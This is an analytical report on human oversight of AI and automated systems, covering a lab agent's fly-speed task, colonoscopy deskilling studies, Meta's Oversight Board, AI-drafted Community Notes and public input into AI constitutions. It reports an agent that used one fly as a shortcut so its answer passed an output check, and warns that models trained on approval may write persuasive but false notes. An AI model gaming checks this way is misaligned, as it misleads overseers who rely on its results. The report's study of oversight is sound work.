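### The fly that stood in for the group

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's answers were within the permitted margin of error, so an automatic check would have passed them.

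Ryo, the lead researcher, and his team reviewed how the agent had reached those answers. The agent had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a faster or slower fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer, and a scientist who had checked only the first result would have had no reason to expect the error.

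Passi and Singh name four components of effective oversight, which overlap with the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues but leave out the overseer's intentions:

- Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Ryo also had to know the laboratory's method to recognise a departure from it.
- Observation means being able to see and interpret the steps the agent took, as well as its answer.
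- Control means being able to direct the agent's work, for example by limiting the data it can use or forbidding a shortcut.
- Timely intervention means stopping, correcting or undoing the work before an error spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they studied still put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

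Such an account has to be short. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them, which is probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

Ryo had a much quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the data. The check takes moments, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

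It also misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in science, counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs, the lines still alternate and the plot looks normal, so a reviewer needs to know programming as well as flies to catch the error.

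Experts can also control an agent by giving it better instructions. The team debated whether to give agents only a goal and the data, or also intermediate steps and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse instructions but cost more to run with the detailed ones. Detailed instructions also take the scientist's time, and only someone who already knows the method can write them.

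*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) concludes from tests of a spreadsheet agent that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. The fly case is a partial exception because the team found the shortcut only afterwards, but this was a test and nobody had relied on the result. An error found that late in a company's live accounts could already have led to a wrong payment.

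The fieldwork shows that experts can catch errors that an output check misses, but not how often they do, because nobody counted the errors the team overlooked. The team's job was also to examine agents, and a scientist who only wanted the result would have had less time and less reason to look. Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations to give overseers dedicated time, training and authority, and to decide in advance who may halt an agent or demand that it repeat its work. Authority also made a difference in software. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a harmful change was refused by an open-source maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter a shared software project.

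### Bainbridge's irony

The Allegheny screeners had learned to judge a family's records by doing it without a score. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants, pointed out that automation takes away this kind of practice. An operator who runs a plant by hand learns how it responds. Once a computer runs it, the operator mostly watches, and unused skills fade. But the operator still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest.

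The first people to supervise an automated system can rely on what they learned before it arrived, but their successors never had that practice. A study of the first group may therefore make oversight look more sustainable than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after 2016 would catch the same errors as the screeners they studied.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The most discussed evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

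*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

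The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The association with AI remained after adjustment for age and sex. A bigger concern is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

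The examinations with AI add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Routine use of AI may have made the doctors less watchful even when it was on. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both rates, and the study cannot rule that out.

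Budzyń and colleagues point out that the effect, if real, could bias randomised trials that compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it. If the doctors working without AI have become worse because they use it on other days, the trials will exaggerate how much it helps.

Even if the fall is real, it does not prove that the doctors lost a skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Lost attention might return within days, without the retraining that a lost skill would require.

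### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across, a less established measure than adenoma detection. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. The results do not rule out a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points, but they provide no positive evidence of one.

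Less experienced doctors found more with AI, rising from 31.9% to 39.5%. When they stopped using it, they found 36.3%, which was about the same as before AI after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. Using AI had apparently neither improved nor weakened their own skill.

The Norwegian trial was prospective (planned before the data were collected), but it did not repeat the Polish study exactly. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

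A three-year Japanese study does not fit that explanation easily, because AI remained in use in half of the hospital's examination rooms. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better at finding them without AI, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, and this ordinary learning could hide a small harm caused by AI.

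*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. In a reply to letters about that study, the Polish researchers described it as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. A lasting loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists seems unlikely to be large, but a temporary loss of attention remains possible.

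These results do not refute Bainbridge, because the doctors in all three studies kept inspecting the bowel themselves even when the AI was on. A loan clerk who reads only the software's recommendation has given up much more of the work. The studies also do not settle what happens to people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that AI-assisted training improved doctors' later performance, but they assessed only six doctors.

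Letting a skill fade is also sometimes reasonable, as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to whether the camera has covered the whole bowel, or to what should happen next. They consider this shift unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods with the AI off. The World Economic Forum article recommends the same for office work, comparing it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. It says employers should be responsible for providing this practice, so that it does not depend on each person's good intentions.

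### How much practice to keep

Suppose ten doctors at a clinic perform 5,000 colonoscopies a year, and the clinic wants to know how many they should do without AI.

The evidence doesn't clearly show how much practice without AI doctors need to keep their skill. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If they did lose skill, working without AI nearly half the time was not enough to prevent it, and this clinic would need more than 2,300 unassisted examinations a year. Experienced doctors may need none if the Norwegian results are a better guide.

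The clinic could measure its own doctors instead, but that also takes many examinations. The Norwegian researchers originally planned for 1,376 colonoscopies in each phase, across both groups of doctors, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. Detecting a five-point fall would take roughly as many. The clinic would need 1,376 examinations from before it introduced AI as a baseline, then another 1,376 with the AI off. The second set is 28% of a year's work, or 14% a year over two years. The results would cover only the team as a whole. Each doctor would contribute about 69 examinations a year, so checking one doctor with the same precision would take 20 years.

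Practising without AI would harm some patients. In the later months of the Polish study, the detection rate was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it. The average gain in 20 randomised trials was 8.1 points, according to a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If doctors did 688 examinations a year without AI, between 20 and 56 patients would leave with adenomas that AI would have helped to find. If AI does nothing for experienced doctors, as the Norwegian results suggest, practising without it does patients no harm, but the clinic also has little reason to use AI.

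This practice would be a poor way to prepare for the AI breaking down. If it prevents a six-point fall in what doctors can find alone, the AI would have to be unavailable for between about 330 and 930 examinations a year before the practice gained as many detections as it lost. A better reason to preserve the skill is that doctors also need it when the AI is on, to find growths that it doesn't mark. None of these studies measured how many they find that way.

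Recorded examinations would be a less burdensome way to practise. Each doctor could watch 50 videos a year with the AI's markings removed, some showing growths that other doctors had identified. At ten minutes per video, this would take the ten doctors 83 hours a year, and no patient would get a worse examination. The videos would also serve as a seeded-error test, but watching them would not train doctors to handle the camera.

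For decisions made on paper, practice can be part of ordinary work. A screener or loan clerk could judge a few cases each week before seeing the software's score, then compare their judgment with it. This takes some time but doesn't reduce accuracy, because they still see the score before making the final decision.

### The cost of a supply of skilled people

Scalable human agency needs people who can tell when the software is wrong, and some of the work of keeping them skilled grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If the clinic grew to 50,000 colonoscopies a year, 688 examinations without AI, only 1.4% of the total, would still be enough to measure the team's average. But every additional doctor needs individual practice. An organisation can therefore keep its reviewers skilled much more easily if it sends a few selected cases to a small group than if it hires more reviewers every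 time the software makes more decisions.

An organisation also has to replace the skilled reviewers who leave. Suppose a hotline has 30 screeners, all trained before its scoring tool arrived, and a fifth of the staff leave each year. About half of the original screeners would remain after three years, and a third after five. To give newcomers the same grounding, the hotline could have them work without scores for their first six months. With six new screeners a year, an average of three people, or a tenth of the team, would be working without scores at any time. They would still answer calls, but they would need extra supervision and might make mistakes that the score would have prevented.

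Reviewers get less practice at catching errors as software improves. Someone who checks 100 files a day will meet one error a day if the software is wrong once in 100 files, but only one about every five months if it is wrong once in 10,000, which is too rarely to learn from. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people reviewing carefully rises sharply as errors become rarer, because the effort is almost always wasted. Planting one error a day would restore the practice and let the employer pay for errors caught instead of files closed.

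## Content moderation: the Oversight Board and Community Notes

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts a social media platform removes, restricts, labels or leaves alone. Large platforms make millions of these decisions, and no company could hire enough people to study each post as carefully as the Allegheny screeners studied a family's records. Two platforms have very different ways of having people oversee the software. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, pays a small board of outside experts to rule on a few difficult cases and explain its reasons. X, formerly Twitter, lets a large crowd of volunteers write and rate short notes on misleading posts, and a formula uses their ratings to select which notes to show.

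### A few rulings for billions of users

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020, with academics, media veterans and civil society figures among its members. It selects cases from users' appeals against Meta's decisions. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the Board's rulings on whether to remove a post bind Meta, but its recommendations for changing the rules do not. The Board can therefore only advise on the rules that govern all other posts.

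Suppose a platform checks 100 million posts a year and wrongly removes one in a thousand. It would make 100,000 mistakes, and a board that corrected one every working day would fix about 250 of them. By that count, the Oversight Board is a symbolic intermediary, a small body that represents human control to the public but can affect few of the decisions.

Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, argues that a few precedents can govern many cases at Meta, and calls the Board a model for "governing content at scale". One of her examples concerns posts that Meta removes after a government reports them as illegal. On the Board's advice, Meta gave the people affected more specific notices. It also notified more of them, and the rate rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The advice took the Board the same effort whether it reached a hundred people or a million,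 much like the credit officer's decision to have a lending model rebuilt.

It is harder to say how often this happens. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and Meta had completed, was working on or said it was already doing 74% of them. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* says that Meta has implemented 75%. If that figure was calculated the same way, it overstates the Board's influence. Work that Meta was already doing fails the removal test, because it would have gone ahead without the Board. The percentage also counts a reworded notice the same as a new rule on hate speech.

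A precedent also changes nothing unless Meta's systems apply it. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. Meta had removed an Instagram account belonging to the American protest movement No Kings before the midterm elections. In Brazil, it had wrongly enforced its fraud rules against the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during an election campaign. Meta's cross-check programme ensures human review before the company acts against important civic accounts, and the Board could not see why No Kings was not included.

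After problems with Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work succeeds. Four years later, Meta still reports activity, such as the number of accounts it removes, rather than effectiveness. Meta could test the effect of a precedent by running 1,000 posts that raise the same issue through its systems before and after changing a rule. If the change prevented 600 wrong removals, that one ruling would have done more than two years of daily rulings on single posts.

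Meta also decides whether the Board continues to exist. Social Media Today, citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that the company considered abandoning it in 2026. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that Meta agreed in May to fund it through 2028. On 9 September Meta began testing its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards ending its professional fact-checking programme there. Despite its dependence on Meta, the Board objected the next day, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. Meta is free to ignore this advice, although the change would affect far more posts than all of the Board's binding rulings together.

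### Appeals in the European Union

In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms rights of appeal that do not depend on Meta's goodwill. Article 20 requires platforms to involve "appropriately qualified staff" in handling users' complaints. Verfassungsblog points out that this brings a person in only after the moderation decision has been made. Software can still make that first decision, and a review may come too late to undo the harm. Article 21 lets users take their complaint on to an independent dispute body.

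One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about six platforms and charges users nothing. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which people and organisations sent the centre more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre had decided some 10,300 of those by the end of the period. Its staff reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59%.

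That 59% covers only the decisions people disputed, so it is not the platforms' error rate. It also depends heavily on one kind of dispute. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases and 48% of the rest.

The other 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total, went in the user's favour by default because the platform had not sent the content. Nobody at the Centre judged the platform's decision in those cases. Most were about suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and could review the content in fewer than 150. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board has also raised concerns about due process when Meta bans accounts.

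Platforms do not have to carry out the Centre's decisions, so a user who wins may gain nothing. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the decisions against it on which it had replied (around 100 cases), and TikTok had carried out half of 20. If platforms carried out half of the 1,714 reversals that followed a review, a person's judgement would have changed the outcome in about 8% of all the Centre's decisions. The true share could be lower, because the platforms may have replied mainly when they were willing to act.

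Decisions took 65 days on average. In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026. That delay is tolerable for a photograph, but a post about next week's vote would be restored too late to matter. Each review also takes staff time, and the Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. The Centre can influence cases it doesn't review by reporting patterns in those it does. In the year's reviewed cases it reversed 65% of removals made under platforms' rules on restricted goods, which gives regulators a reason to examine how platforms apply those rules in other cases.

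### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with sources, and other volunteers rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. These ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X does not simply average them, because the larger political camp could then outvote the smaller one. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the core of the method, which predicts each rating from a sum:

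predicted rating = *m* + *a* + *n* + (*u* × *v*)

- *m* is the general mean, which reflects how favourably people rate notes overall.
- *a* is the rater term. It is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- *n* is the note term, the note's appeal after allowing for everything else.
- *u* is the rater's viewpoint and *v* is the note's. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

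Software searches for the values that best fit all the ratings at once. It estimates raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without any data on their politics. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, observe that the result closely matches the left-right divide. The method attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, so a note gets a high *n* only from support that viewpoint does not explain. X shows the note to everyone if *n* exceeds a threshold.

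For example, take 80 left-leaning raters with *u* = −1 and 20 right-leaning raters with *u* = +1. Let the general mean be 0.5 and all the rater terms zero. The left-leaning raters' average rating is then *L* = 0.5 + *n* − *v*, and the right-leaning raters' average is *R* = 0.5 + *n* + *v*. Adding these equations eliminates *v*, so *n* = (*L* + *R*)/2 − 0.5. Each camp has the same weight, whatever its size. Suppose the platform shows notes with an *n* of at least 0.25.

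| | Left raters who say "helpful" | Right raters who say "helpful" | Overall support | Note viewpoint *v* | Note term *n* | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Note C | 80 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 88% | −0.3 | 0.20 | No |

Notes A and B have the same number of supporters, but all of A's come from one camp. Note C has the most supporters but stays hidden. With unanimous support from the left, it would need half of the right-leaning raters to be shown, and it has two-fifths.

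The real system also pulls every note term towards zero, and only ratings can counter that pull. Li and Bakker explain that notes with few ratings therefore get lower scores. Suppose the pull on Note B is as strong as five ratings, and the two camps supply equal numbers of raters. Its term would be 0.15 after five ratings and would reach the threshold of 0.25 only after 25. This protects readers from notes backed only by a few friends, but it also delays good notes.

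The formula does not measure truth. If one camp rejects an accurate correction because it dislikes the conclusion, the formula treats the note exactly like Note A. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calls this a veto for partisans and says it routinely hides accurate notes on very popular false posts, even after thousands of people have rated them. A defender could answer that a correction only one side believes would not inform the other side anyway, but that answer is weaker for false claims about where to vote or which medicine to take, because a correction that reached even half the readers would prevent harm.

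### What notes achieve, and how late

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) summarise research on the notes that X shows. They work on Community Notes for X, but the studies they cite are mostly by outside academics. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. In a study of notes about Covid-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

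Notes prevent fewer reposts the later they appear. If a note appears after a post has received 80% of the reposts it would otherwise get, a 46% cut in the remainder prevents only 9% of the total. If it appears at 20%, it prevents 37%. Mündges points out that a popular post usually gets most of its views in the first few hours, before a note is likely to appear.

X shows about 10% of notes, according to Mündges. Partisan disagreement is only part of the reason, because Miller and colleagues found that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten, so too few people had rated them for the crowd to decide. Some of these notes were on posts that hardly anyone saw, and others may have been wrong or unnecessary, so the 90% that stay hidden are not a measure of how many useful corrections readers missed.

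### Machines draft, people rate

In June 2025 Li and colleagues, some of whom work at X, proposed letting language models write notes while people continue to rate them. They argued that readers' trust in Community Notes depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. X accepted the first AI writer that September. Anyone may build one, but it must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers see its work. X then sets its daily limit according to its success rate, the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A writer with a 10% rate may publish 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may publish 500.

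The number of notes that X shows each day rose by 86% in the following year, according to Miller and colleagues. In June 2026 their own program, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. Without the AI writers, up to 42% of these posts would have had no note, though volunteers might have written notes for some of them if an AI had not already done so.

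People still rate every note before X shows it, but software now greatly influences which notes they rate. The Community Writer uses one model to predict which posts are likely to end up with an approved note, and skips many of the others. Two language models then draft notes, and further models discard drafts that raters would probably not approve. The Community Writer submitted notes for only 12% to 30% of the posts for which it had drafted one, depending on how it found the post. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and can delete a note after just three if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail.

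Screening drafts before volunteers rate them saves scarce attention, as does selective reading of coding agents' actions, but volunteers cannot approve a good note they never see. X could measure the loss by sending raters a random sample of the discarded drafts and counting how many they approve. The screening also favours what raters liked before, so unfamiliar kinds of correction may be less likely to pass. Volunteers can write such notes themselves, which is one reason to keep human writers.

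Li and Bakker, who also worked on the 2025 proposal, tested their own AI writer on X over three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes nearly ten points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Yet X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had slightly higher scores, but the difference in how many reached the display threshold was not statistically significant.

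All these results concern what raters find helpful, which may differ from what is true. Li and colleagues warn that a model optimised for helpfulness scores could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes and assemble convincing evidence for them. One of the Community Writer's models was specially trained on what people found helpful. This raises the concern that Mitchell and colleagues describe for coding agents, that training on people's approval rewards whatever is easy to approve. X could run a seeded-error test by giving raters 100 polished notes that each contain one false claim, withholding those notes from the public, and counting how many pass.

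Since February 2026, volunteers on X have been able not only to rate notes but also to suggest changes to an AI draft, which the model then revises. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes up to May. The suggestions improved the drafts, especially when they challenged the main claim. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the status X requires for display, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone.

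Collaborative notes may have covered harder posts, since about three-quarters of those posts had no other note. They also had too few raters. Half had five or fewer, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the old ratings over to the new version and notifying the people who gave them.

### Judgement, legitimacy and volume

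If volunteers give 20,000 ratings a day and each note needs ten, they can decide on at most 2,000 notes a day, whether AI writers propose 2,000 or 20,000. Good selection of drafts makes each rating more useful, but the amount of human judgement grows only if more people rate or the platform uses each judgement more than once.

Meta's figures show how much reusing fact-checks can matter. Mündges reports that 1.4 million American contributors produced some 50,000 published notes on Meta's platforms in about a year and a half. In the EU, Meta attached fact-checking labels to more than 49 million items in 2025. He explains that volunteers must write and rate a new note for each copy of a post, while Meta's software automatically extends a fact-checker's verdict to matching copies. The EU total therefore counts labelled items, not separate judgements. If each verdict covered about 1,000 copies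 on average, fact-checkers would have made roughly as many judgements as the volunteers did.

Li and colleagues propose that software attach an approved Community Note to new posts that make the same claim. This would extend one judgement to many posts, as an Oversight Board precedent is meant to, but the software could attach a note where it does not belong. For example, a note that corrects a false caption may be wrong on a post that shares the picture to mock it. Volunteers could check a random sample of matches. If one match in 20 were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one bad match about 95% of the time.

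Legitimacy is harder to extend in this way. The Board earns it by publishing reasons that other people can criticise, but it can't write an opinion for every removal. When a post is removed because of a precedent, the user gets a software interpretation of the Board's reasons. Community Notes offers agreement between people who usually disagree instead of a reasoned ruling. There is some evidence people value the result. Miller and colleagues cite research in which notes that explained the problem with a post raised trust in fact-checking more than generic warnings did.

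That research predates the large share of AI-written notes, and the raters may not represent everyone else. De and colleagues found that people who rated collaborative notes were more politically polarised than other raters and had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252. Nearly 5% of their suggestions objected to using AI at all. X labels AI notes for its raters. It could test whether the wider public cares by showing some readers the same label and comparing their trust in the note with that of readers who don't see it.

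## Public input into how AI models behave

Volunteers on Community Notes judge one note at a time, so their influence depends on how much time they spend. But a rule for how a language model should behave applies to every answer the model gives, however many people use it. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked roughly a thousand people what such rules should be.

Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, or constitution. A grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of response the grader picks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the crowdworker ratings that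 guide an older method. But Anthropic employees compiled the list of principles.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and a partner organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, opened that list to public input. They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, who voted on each other's statements on an online platform called Polis. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They also needed some familiarity with generative AI, because people in pilot runs without this requirement submitted off-topic statements. The requirement made the results more usable, but it excluded people who had never heard of a technology that may still affect them.

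The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements.

To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The score for a statement is the share of group A that agrees with it multiplied by the share of group B that agrees:

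consensus = *P*(A agrees) × *P*(B agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement equally popular in both groups needed agreement from about 85% of each. The groups had 708 and 386 members in the raw data, so a statement supported by 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would have the support of 89% of all participants, but it would score 0.69 and fail. A statement supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and pass.

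*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. That is only partly fair, since the larger group cannot pass a principle alone. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. People with a rare illness would probably be scattered across both groups and could lose every vote that mattered to them.

The scores were also imprecise, so some statements near the cut-off probably passed or failed by chance. Even if every vote had gone to one of the 275 remaining statements, each would have received only about 139 votes on average, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. With 49 votes, the margin of error around 85% agreement is about ten percentage points either way.

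A method that looks for consensus gives little guidance where people disagree. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, lists two statements that were left out of the public constitution because the groups were divided. One would have had the AI prioritize the common good over individual rights, and the other individual liberty over collective welfare. Huang and colleagues also relied on the model to weigh conflicting principles, so the process settled the easier questions but left some of the hardest to the model.

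### What the public's model did differently

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained two small models, the Public model and the Standard model, which differed only in their constitution. The two scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. Disability was among the categories with the largest differences.

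Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the Standard model led by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant.

On political survey questions, the Public model's answers resembled those of Americans slightly less than the Standard model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. This is probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, so declining can follow the public's wishes even though it makes the model's answers less like the public's. The Public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

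The Public model was a research model, and Anthropic's commercial models got much less from the public input process. According to *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic added one principle from that process to the constitution of Claude 3, the family of models it announced in March 2024. Under that principle, the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the constitution's other principles were the same as in 2023.

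### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom were in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Spec or propose rules.

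This approach avoids a weakness of Anthropic's. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should be respectful, but people may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. Ranking actual responses reveals that disagreement. However, OpenAI selected the prompts, so participants could not raise a subject that the company had left out.

OpenAI compared the rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model read the Spec and rank the same responses. The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weak evidence that people endorse the Spec itself because, as OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the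 rules. Another model reading the same text might agree with the participants more or less often.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the manual version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, such as what participants wanted when a user only hinted at suicidal thoughts. But OpenAI says the manual version will not scale well to more participants, so it has the same limit as the clerk with four hundred files.

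OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. Two secondary summaries describe the results, and one of them, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), gives the wording of an adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new text allows political content on any subject, including a particular politician or party, as long as it is for a broad audience and does not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. This makes clear that a user may ask for a speech in favour of a named candidate under those conditions.

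LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI turned down two other requests from many participants, at least for the time being. OpenAI refused to let the models write political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. It put off letting them write erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

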